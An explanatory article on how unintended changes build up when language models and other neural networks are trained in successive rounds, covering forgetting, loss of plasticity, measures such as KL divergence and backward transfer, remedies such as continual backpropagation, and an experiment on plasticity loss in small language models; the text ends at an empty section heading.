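# Compounding Drift When Language Models Are Trained Round after Round

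## What a round of training changes and how drift is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train such a model in rounds. In each round, they train the latest version further, on newer text, a new task or fresh judgements about which answers people prefer, and the result becomes the starting point for the next round. A round usually achieves roughly what the developers intended, but it also causes unintended changes, called drift. For example, the model may lose a skill, comply with more dangerous requests or start writing longer answers. The next round inherits these changes, so small side effects could add up over many rounds, or each round could leave the model more fragile for the next. The side effects could also level off, or a later round could undo them.

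### How one version becomes the next

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers set those numbers by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, websites and papers. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of repeated training in language models, defines the loss that pretraining minimises as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that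 lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the shift.

The simplest reason a round of training has side effects is that the gradient reflects only the current batch. If changing a weight improves the model's results on that batch, the update changes it, even if other behaviors depend on that weight.

A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further with the same loss, on a much smaller collection of prompts paired with good answers. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a cheaper method that freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this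 reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A developer can later merge the adapter into the weights, or subtract it again to recover the original. After another round of full fine-tuning on the merged weights, subtraction no longer recovers the original, so the developer needs a saved copy. The model's behaviour can still change while W₀ is frozen, because its outputs depend on W₀ + BA.

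People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of such choices. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and people mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a single score. Its training assumes that only the gap between two scores matters: a gap of zero means even odds, and a large gap means near certainty that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally the language model writes answers of its own, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards those that score well. In this literature the language model goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The objective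 is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where x is a prompt, y a response, π_θ the policy in training and r_φ(x, y) the reward model's score. π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen model, normally the fine-tuned one from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy lies from it. To compute it, one takes responses that the new policy writes, asks how much likelier each one is under the new policy than under the reference, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. β sets the price of distance, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring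 answers.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to do without a separate reward model. In the objective's exact solution, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rearranging this solution gives the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and under the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, and it makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. It still needs a β and a reference policy.

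Training every new version from scratch would prevent inherited drift, but Chen and colleagues consider repeated pretraining far too expensive to be practical. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how one round of preference training leads to the next. The latest policy generates response pairs for a new set of judgements, a reward model learns from these judgements alone or pooled with older ones, and training resumes from the latest policy or an earlier one. An oddity in one version can therefore reach its successor through the weights, the text that people judge, or the scores based on those judgements.

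### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes one of these side effects in an experiment that the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. They trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later, accuracy on the old sums was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right. By contrast, in an older study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers who learned a second list of word pairs forgot the first list gradually.

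French explains the collapse by treating every possible setting of the weights as a point in a space. Learning the old sums brings the network to a point that works for them. Learning the new sums moves it to another point, and nothing in the procedure keeps it within the region that works for both. In some parts of the space, a very small step is enough to undo the earlier learning. The shared weights that cause this forgetting also allow the network to generalise. Researchers call this tension the stability-plasticity dilemma, because a network open to new material risks losing the old, and protecting the old tends to interfere with learning the new.

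The old result also holds for current architectures, at least at small scale. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports on a transformer (the design behind today's language models) with two million parameters that learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition on three-digit inputs, one task after another. Under ordinary training, each new task wiped out accuracy on the earlier ones. Replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into later training, preserved the older skills. Storing the examples wasn't necessary, because a frozen copy of the model could generate them.

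To measure forgetting, one tests old tasks again. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) introduced a standard summary, backward transfer. If a_{k,j} is the score on task j after round k, then after K rounds

$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\big(a_{K,j}-a_{j,j}\big).$$

If a model scored 80 on a task just after learning it and 65 at the end, that task contributes −15 to the average. Gains on other tasks can hide a collapse on one. The average also makes a model that never learned much look better than it is, because it has little to forget. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) therefore separately reports how much each round improved the task it was meant to teach.

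General-purpose models have no definite list of old tasks to retest, so researchers use public benchmarks, and the choice of benchmark can decide the result. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new documents. Its instruction-following score fell by nearly 15 points and its mathematics score by more than 25. Across their experiments, scores for abilities that mostly date from pretraining, such as general knowledge, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have reported almost no forgetting. The more a skill had gained from post-training (fine-tuning and preference training), the more of it was lost, with a correlation of about 0.9.

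A low score also does not prove that an ability is gone. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, measured "savings", the time a network needs to relearn what it seems to have lost. Networks that failed every old item often relearned them very quickly, though later studies also found deeper forgetting.

Loss of plasticity makes a network slow to learn new material, even if it keeps all its old skills. McCloskey and Cohen's network had the opposite problem, since it learned the new material but forgot the old. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, define loss of plasticity as a decline in a model's ability to improve on a target under a fixed training budget. They put a model through a long training run on eight languages other than Vietnamese. At intervals, they trained a copy of it on five billion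 tokens of Vietnamese and recorded the copy's error on held-out Vietnamese text as it learned. They then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese would still be new to the model at the next test. Their measure is the area under the error curve, and a larger area means slower learning. Knowledge carried over from the other languages also shrinks the area, so it can mask a decline in learning ability for a while.

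### Shifting distributions and growing traits

"Distribution drift" can mean that the distribution of the training data has changed, often on purpose, as when a developer trains on news in one round and medical articles in the next. It can also mean that the distribution of the model's own outputs has changed. Wolf and colleagues point out that this second kind of drift causes a problem in preference training. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data. This can lead to overoptimisation, where the policy's scores rise while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls.

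KL divergence from the original model measures output drift and may also predict forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured it on prompts from the new task, so the old training data isn't needed. A curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image classifier and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, which means a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation. In some of its comparisons, the larger KL did not go with more forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning and saw about the same losses in instruction following, mathematics and coding as without it. KL is worth recording, but it can't replace testing the old skills.

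The KL divergences from individual rounds also don't add up to the total divergence. For two bell curves of equal width, KL grows with the square of the gap between their centres, so ten equal steps in one direction end at a hundred times the KL of a single step, while ten equal steps that alternate in direction end where they began. A small KL in every round is therefore weak evidence about the total. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference policy, the KL penalty in the training objective likewise limits only the change within that round.

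An unwanted trait can grow while every benchmark stays flat, so one has to measure it directly, using counts such as words per answer, the share of answers that endorse a user's mistaken view, or the frequency of a pet phrase. Safety behaviour needs two measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 models and found practically no correlation between them (−0.03). On one benchmark, the model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. These results compare different models, and the two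 rates could still move together within one model over successive rounds, which is another reason to track both.

These rates are noisy. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to run large models, used a second model to label the responses to 472 harmful requests. Rerunning an unchanged model with the prompts in a different order moved the attack success rate by up to 2.75 percentage points, so a two-point rise after one round may be noise. The rates also depend on which model does the judging. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judge models agreed well on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance, so a comparison of ten versions needs to use the same judge for all ten.

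### Adding up, compounding, levelling off

Suppose a skill or trait starts at 100 and every round changes it by 5, either 5 points or 5% of its current value.

| Change per round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Effect of the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 5 points | 95 | 75 | 50 | −5.0 |
| Loses 5% of what remains | 95 | 77.4 | 59.9 | −3.2 |
| Grows by 5% | 105 | 127.6 | 162.9 | +7.8 |

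All three rows show accumulation, because the side effects add up in the same direction. The second row also shows saturation, because later rounds take away less than earlier ones did. The third row speeds up, and the trait ends about 63% larger, where a steady 5 points a round would have made it 50% larger. Proportional change can therefore slow a loss and speed up growth. Both rows compound in the financial sense, but for drift the word has a narrower meaning. A round compounds earlier ones if it does more damage, or amplifies a trait more, than it would have done to the original model. By that standard the second row does not compound, and the third does only if change is measured in points rather than percentages, so the scale needs to be stated. The upper limit of a scale can also mislead. *DataRx* (2026), which tracks attack success before and after fine-tuning, started with Mistral-7B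 at 65.5% on one test and Qwen2.5-7B at 9.5%. Mistral could rise by only 34.5 points, so a slowdown near the top of the scale would not mean that its safety training had become more robust.

Researchers can test for compounding by giving the same round of training, with the same data and settings, to both the original model and one that has already had further training. If the second model loses more ability, the earlier training made the later round more harmful. A falling performance curve can't establish this, however steep it gets, because the tenth round may have used harsher data than the first. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, ran a similar test on pretraining. They applied the same fine-tuning, or random noise of the same size, to small models pretrained on different amounts of text. The models trained on more text lost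 more of their general ability to predict text. Extra pretraining had also made the base models better, so whether the final model is better depends on which effect is larger.

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, ran the test on rounds of fine-tuning. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base trained on 579 of the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, about eight times each. Another trained on 4,480 solutions once each, in the same number of updates. Both then solved about 95% of a held-out set of competition problems, as did the untouched base model. Next, all three trained for one pass on 8,544 everyday instructions, with no mathematics training included. The base model went from 94.7% to 94.5% and the copy trained on each solution once went from 94.6% to 94.8%. The copy trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, a loss 9.2 points larger than the base model's. The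 difference between the two copies was 9.6 points, and this is the cleaner comparison because both continued their own adapters in the last stage, while the base model started with a new one.

So an earlier round can make a later one more harmful without any visible change in the scores measured between them. Earlier training does not always have this effect, as the once-trained copy shows. Another model trained on the drilled problems just as often but saw a new solution each time, and it was not harmed, which suggests that repeating the same texts caused the harm. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Under a harsher version of the last stage, the extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across training runs.

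The same experiment clearly shows reversal, in which later training undoes earlier drift. The harsher stage had lowered the first drilled copy's score to 59.3%. One update of reasoning training on new problems raised it to 84.7%, and five updates closed nearly the whole gap to the once-trained model. Twenty updates on chat answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked about as well. The model had kept the ability, as had the old networks that relearned quickly, but a developer who stopped after the instruction round would have released a model that couldn't use it.

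## Image classifiers and a simulated robot that stopped learning

Demonstrating loss of plasticity takes thousands of training runs, which is practical only with small networks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image classifiers and a simulated robot on long sequences of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). Each task counts as a round here because the network starts it with the weights from the previous one. The researchers measured how well the network learned each new task.

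### Thousands of picture tasks

ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs. The researchers took 1,000 of its categories, with 700 small images in each, and paired the categories at random. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. Later pairs are no harder than earlier ones on average, so a lasting fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning.

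The network had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and three fully connected layers, the last with one output for each of the two categories. Whenever the task changed, the researchers set the weights leading into those outputs to zero and kept the rest. On early tasks the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was still learning something. But its hidden layers were contributing almost nothing by then, since a linear network, which has no hidden layers and only weighs and adds up pixel values, also gets about 77%.

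The learning rate changed the timing of the decline but didn't prevent it. At 0.01, the network did best on the first two tasks and later fell below the linear network's accuracy. At smaller rates, accuracy rose before it fell, and ended slightly above the linear network's.

The second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and an 18-layer residual network, a common design with connections that skip layers. The network began with five categories and received five more at each of 19 later stages, with 200 passes through the data per stage. Images from the old categories stayed in the training data, which largely ruled out forgetting as a factor. Because telling 100 categories apart is harder than telling five apart, the researchers compared the network at each stage with a freshly initialised one trained on the same categories.

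Up to 40 categories, the network already trained in earlier stages did better than the one trained from scratch. After that it fell behind, and at 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower. Anyone who had stopped the experiment after eight stages would have concluded that earlier training helps, because the harm appeared only later. This comparison is close to the test for compounding.

### The ant

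The simulated robot was a four-legged "ant" with eight joints. It earned reward for moving forward and lost some for violent movements and hard contact with the ground. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use in RLHF. Every two million time steps, the researchers changed the floor's friction to a value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the ant had to find a new way to walk.

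Standard PPO did well until the friction first changed, then kept getting worse. The decline was partly due to Adam, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a much slower average of their squares. A sudden large gradient therefore raises the numerator long before the denominator, which causes a very large weight update. Making both averages update at the same rate helped considerably, but performance still declined as the friction kept changing.

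The ant eventually failed even on a floor that never changed. Its reward rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Experiments on this task usually stop at around three million steps, which may be why few people had noticed the collapse. In reinforcement learning, the data shift even when the environment stays the same, because a robot that walks differently has different experiences. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both kinds of damage, saying that the ant forgot a good gait and could no longer relearn one.

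### Dead units, large weights and redundant features

To see what had gone wrong inside the network, Dohare and colleagues turned to a problem that needed less computation. They took 60,000 images of handwritten digits and shuffled the pixels, using the same shuffle for every image within a task and a new one for each of 800 tasks. The network they trained on these tasks had three hidden layers of 2,000 units each. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. This network used ReLU, which leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The researchers measured three things that changed as learning got worse.

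One measure was the share of dead units, which output zero for every image. The gradient for the weights leading into a dead unit is also zero, so training doesn't change them. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, the share levelled off at around 60%.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a more extreme case in Rainbow, a program that learns to play Atari video games. Rainbow played a fixed cycle of games, with 20 million frames on each visit. By the tenth visit to *Alien*, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first visit, compared with 75% for a copy that had played only *Alien*. Its errors were still large, so it had plenty left to learn, but fewer than 1% of units in the later layers had nonzero outputs, and the gradients had almost vanished.

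Abbas and colleagues then replaced ReLU with a function that outputs one value for the sum and one for its negative, so that one of the two is nearly always above zero. With this change, Rainbow matched or beat its first-visit performance each time it returned to any of five games. The new function was no better than ReLU on a single game played from scratch, so the improvement seems to come from keeping units active. This is stronger evidence that dead units impair learning than a correlation between their number and falling performance. But Rainbow still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it.

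The average size of the weights also grew. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. For example, with the loss ½(100x² + y²), a learning rate of 0.01 brings x to zero in one step but shrinks y by only 1% per step, so y takes 69 steps to halve. A rate above 0.02 would shrink y faster, but x would overshoot zero by more each step and diverge.

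The third change was a fall in the effective rank of the hidden layers, roughly the number of distinct features their units provide. To calculate it, one arranges a layer's outputs on many images in a matrix, takes the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent patterns), and divides each by their total to get shares p_k. The effective rank is then

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

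Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Training often produces a low effective rank, which does no harm to a task the network has already learned. But it makes the network a poor starting point for the next task, because many units duplicate one another and there are few distinct features to build on.

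These three measures don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, left all three at about the same level as ordinary training, yet the network lost more plasticity. When another method shrank the weights and added noise to them, the network had a lower effective rank than with ordinary training but kept nearly all its plasticity.

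### Continual backpropagation

A new network starts with small, varied random weights, and training reduces that variety. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of it. It performs the usual update with backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, and then resets a very small number of units that seem to contribute least.

To find them, it keeps a score u for every hidden unit. After each update the score becomes

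$$u\leftarrow \eta\,u+(1-\eta)\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|,$$

where h is the unit's current output, the w_k are its outgoing weights, and η is 0.99, so the score averages over roughly the last hundred updates. A unit scores low if its output is near zero or if the next layer gives it little weight. Dead units are therefore the first to go.

The replacement rate sets how often the algorithm resets a unit. In the CIFAR-100 experiment it was 0.00001 per unit per update. For a layer of 512 units, this is 0.00512 units per update, and the algorithm adds up these fractions until they reach a whole unit, about once every 200 updates. It then resets the unit with the lowest score in that layer, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero.

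Because of those zeros, the new unit adds nothing to the network's output at first. Removing the old unit can still shift the output slightly, but the algorithm chose that unit because its contribution was small. Gradient descent can then adjust the outgoing weights so that the new unit contributes. A new unit also has a score of zero, which would make it the next candidate for replacement, so the algorithm exempts it for a set number of updates (1,000 in the CIFAR-100 experiment).

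With continual backpropagation, the CIFAR-100 network showed no loss of plasticity and finished with 76.13% accuracy on all 100 categories. On the ImageNet pairs, the method outperformed every alternative over 5,000 tasks. Its final accuracy was only slightly better than a freshly initialised network's, but on the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy in ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a fresh network.

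The score is a rule of thumb. A unit with a large but constant output would score well despite giving the next layer no information about the image. Continual backpropagation also doesn't address forgetting. The score reflects only current data, so a unit that mattered for an old task can score low and lose its weights.

### Shrinking the weights, with and without noise

L2 regularisation is simpler and much older. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero at each update. On the ImageNet pairs, the network kept improving over 5,000 tasks with this penalty alone. On the shuffled digits, the penalty only slowed the decline, because units kept dying and the effective rank kept falling. The ant needed such a strong penalty that it got stuck with a mediocre gait. Adding continual backpropagation allowed a penalty one tenth as large,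 and the ant then walked better.

Shrink and perturb shrinks a network's weights and adds noise to them. Ash and Adams (2019) invented it for a different problem in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained a residual network on half of CIFAR-10, a ten-category image set, and then continued on the whole set. They trained another network on the whole set from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but with the Adam optimizer the continued network scored 74.4% on unseen images and the fresh one 78.0%. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. A few passes over the first half were enough to lower the continued network's final accuracy. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as more came in.

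Some settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting afresh, and the final weights bore little resemblance to the starting ones. Ash and Adams noticed that images new to the network produced much larger gradients than those it had already fitted, so the new images dominated the updates. Their solution was to change every weight θ before each round:

$$\theta\leftarrow\lambda\theta+\text{noise},\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

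In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums) or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output scores by λ^L. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the scores fall to about 22%. The highest-scoring category stays the same, but the network is much less confident, so the old images again produce sizeable gradients. In the experiment with 1,000 images at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting from scratch and took far less training time. L2 regularisation alone didn't close the accuracy gap.

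Dohare and colleagues applied the shrinking and the noise at every update. This almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on the shuffled digits and reduced it on CIFAR-100, but too much noise made the problem worse and too little had no effect. They also point out that Ash and Adams's networks had a different problem, because they could still fit new data but generalised less well from it. It is still unclear whether the two problems share a cause.

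### A collapse in curvature

In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), Prakash, He and colleagues propose a common cause for the dead units, the growing weights and the falling rank. Their explanation concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions through the space of weights. They found that nearly all of these eigenvalues drop to almost zero before a network fails to learn a new task.

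A simplified network, in which each ReLU unit is permanently on or off for a given input, shows why that would matter. The error on a task then splits into independent components, and K updates at learning rate α multiply each one by

$$(1-\alpha\kappa)^K,$$

where κ is the curvature that belongs to that component. Suppose α is 0.01 and K is 1,000. With κ = 1, almost none of the error is left at the end. With κ = 0.001, 99% of it remains. Under a fixed training budget, the network can only remove errors that lie along well-curved directions, and it fails if too few of these are left when the task begins.

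In one run on the ImageNet pairs under ordinary training, many directions were still curved at the start of task 50, but only a few isolated ones remained by task 300. Tasks that began with more curved directions tended to end with higher accuracy. For the shuffled digits, Prakash and colleagues proved that shuffling the pixels leaves the relevant geometry unchanged in an infinitely wide version of the simplified network. The new shuffles therefore shouldn't cause a collapse by themselves, which suggests that the cause is what earlier tasks did to the weights.

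To test the idea, they combined L2 regularisation with a reward for high effective rank, which preserved curvature and plasticity on the ImageNet pairs, staged CIFAR-100, shuffled digits and the ant. The rank reward alone failed on all four. These results are good evidence that curvature predicts failure, but weaker evidence that its collapse causes failure, because the remedy also changes the size of the weights and the variety of the features. On CIFAR-100, the link between curvature and accuracy was clear only for the first ten stages.

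In experiments by Prakash and colleagues, L2 regularisation failed on the ImageNet pairs and continual backpropagation failed on CIFAR-100, though each had worked on the same task for Dohare and colleagues. Unlike Dohare and colleagues, they did not reset the output weights between ImageNet tasks, and on CIFAR-100 they left out the random image alterations and the falling learning rate. These remedies may therefore fail when the training recipe changes slightly.

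### How far this carries over to language models

Language models also learn by gradient descent, usually with Adam or a similar optimizer, so they could in principle lose plasticity in the same way. On the shuffled digits, networks with 10,000 units per layer lost less plasticity than those with 100, but they still lost some, so a larger network is only partly protected. Learning deteriorated with all six activation functions that Dohare and colleagues tried on a small regression problem, so the problem isn't limited to ReLU, which many language models don't use.

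The number of rounds is a more serious difference. A language model may go through a handful of fine-tuning stages, whereas the image classifiers went through up to thousands of tasks. For this reason, Dohare and colleagues expect their method to bring little improvement in ordinary fine-tuning. Ash and Adams also found that earlier training on a different dataset often helped when the new dataset was small but tended to become a disadvantage as that dataset grew.

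Successive rounds of text also have far more in common than two random shuffles of pixels. When Abbas and colleagues had Rainbow cycle through variants of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in *Breakout*. In *Freeway* it relearned faster each time it returned to a variant and exceeded its earlier scores, and in *Space Invaders* it kept performing well in all but one variant. The researchers could not predict which variants would be similar enough for switching between them to be harmless.

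None of these experiments involved a language model, so transformers trained on natural text need to be tested separately. Prakash and colleagues expect that their remedy would need changes for attention layers, the part of a transformer that relates the tokens in a text to one another. The experiments also measured only how well the small networks learned the next task, so they provide no evidence about traits such as verbosity or a weakened tendency to refuse.

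## Language models that adapt more slowly after long training

Transformers trained on ordinary text also lose plasticity, though the loss is small and takes a long time to appear. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra found it in all eight models they trained, which ranged from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table.

### Eight languages in a cycle

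Each model trained on five billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order. Each language's turn counts as a round here. The sequence then repeated, for up to 48 cycles of 40 billion tokens each. At the start of every round, the researchers reset the optimizer and raised the learning rate gradually from a low value, so outdated gradient averages like those that harmed the simulated ant can't explain the results. After this warm-up, the learning rate stayed constant.

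After each cycle, the researchers ran the Vietnamese learning test on a temporary copy of the model and measured its loss about 100 times. The area under the loss curve amounts to the average loss over the test, so it rewards fast learning as well as a good final result. Suppose two copies both go from a loss of 5 to a loss of 3. If one falls steadily throughout the test, its average is 4. If the other falls steadily to 3 by the halfway point and stays there, its average is 3.5. For each cycle k, the researchers reported the percentage change since the first cycle,

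$$100\times\left(\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_k}{\mathrm{AUC}_1}-1\right),$$

where AUC is the area under the curve. A negative value means that the model learns Vietnamese faster than it did after one cycle.

More training at first helped all but the smallest models, thanks to knowledge carried over from the other languages. The area shrank by 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% for the largest. Then the trend reversed, with the two smallest models getting worse right after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The 27-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese fastest after about 80 billion tokens of training, but it had lost the whole gain by 320 billion.

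These effects are small. In the 12- and 27-million-parameter models, a single round of Japanese before the test gave an area about 2% larger than a single round of English. That difference is larger than most of the changes that built up over many cycles. The main comparison avoids this problem by always testing after Russian. The best evidence for a real decline is that the curve eventually turned upwards in every model, generally later in the larger ones.

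The researchers had 100 billion training tokens per language, so any run of more than 20 cycles had to reuse some text. Every model had started to decline before any text was reused, so reuse probably didn't start the decline, but it may have made it worse.

### Predicting the onset

To locate the turning points more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran extra tests after Chinese and German, which affect Vietnamese about as much as Russian does. They smoothed each curve by averaging neighbouring results in threes and took its lowest point as the onset. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of onset and model size then gave

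$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\cdot P^{0.8269},$$

where T is the number of rounds before the decline begins and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size multiplies T by 2^0.8269, or about 1.77. Larger models therefore hold out longer, but the delay grows more slowly than the model does. The table compares the observed onsets with those from the formula.

| Parameters (millions) | Observed onset (rounds) | Onset from the formula (rounds) |
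|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 |

The fit is rough. The 12-million-parameter model declined sooner than the formula suggests, and the 53-million-parameter model held out 22 rounds longer.

For a model with one billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, and multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 360 rounds, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion parameters, the formula gives about 1,800 rounds, or 9 trillion tokens. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiment had less than a third of a billion parameters. The exponent also has a standard error of about 0.10. Changing it by one standard error in either direction, with the fitted line held fixed at the middle of the data, gives a range of 1.3 to 2.5 trillion tokens for the one-billion-parameter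 model and 5 to 15 trillion for the seven-billion-parameter model.

The claim that scale brings diminishing returns is also less certain than the formula suggests. The fitted exponent is less than two standard errors from 1, the value at which the delay would be proportional to size. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law, with a typical error of 11.8 rounds against 11.5. The power law did clearly better when the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its onset from the other seven, with a typical error of 17.9 rounds against 31.1 for the straight line.

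### The same decline on a constant mixture

Mixing the languages together, which removes abrupt switches between them, did not prevent the loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of all eight languages and ran the Vietnamese test every five billion tokens. All three models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly.

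The switches may still speed up the decline. On the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its first test result, compared with 320 billion in the cycle. The comparison is rough, because the first test came after five billion tokens in one experiment and 40 billion in the other. But the switches can't be the whole cause if the decline also occurs without them. A long enough single round can apparently do similar harm, at least in models this small.

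The researchers also checked the networks for the kinds of damage found in the image classifiers, but no measurement matched the decline in learning. The average weight size tended to grow, but in the 53-million-parameter model it grew during the first seven cycles, while learning was still improving. In the 106-million-parameter model, learning began to deteriorate around the eighth cycle, and the weights then shrank until the twentieth.

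The share of dormant units was no better a guide to plasticity loss. These models use the GeLU activation function, which rarely switches a unit off completely, so the researchers counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of the average for its layer. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model went dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though its learning kept getting worse.

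The researchers last measured the entropy of attention heads, the components that set how much weight each earlier token gets when the model processes the current one. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads that weight. They called a head lazy if its entropy was above 90% of the maximum, because it then does little more than average the text, and collapsed if its entropy was below 10%, meaning that it attends to very few tokens. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one, though both lost plasticity. Lazy heads became more common before plasticity declined in the 106-million-parameter model but after it declined in the 12-million-parameter one, so they can't have been the original cause there.

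Several kinds of damage may combine differently in different models. For now, none of these measurements can replace the learning test, and it is unclear which kind of damage a remedy should target. Resetting idle units, as continual backpropagation does, would address only one kind.

### Heavily pretrained models that fine-tune worse

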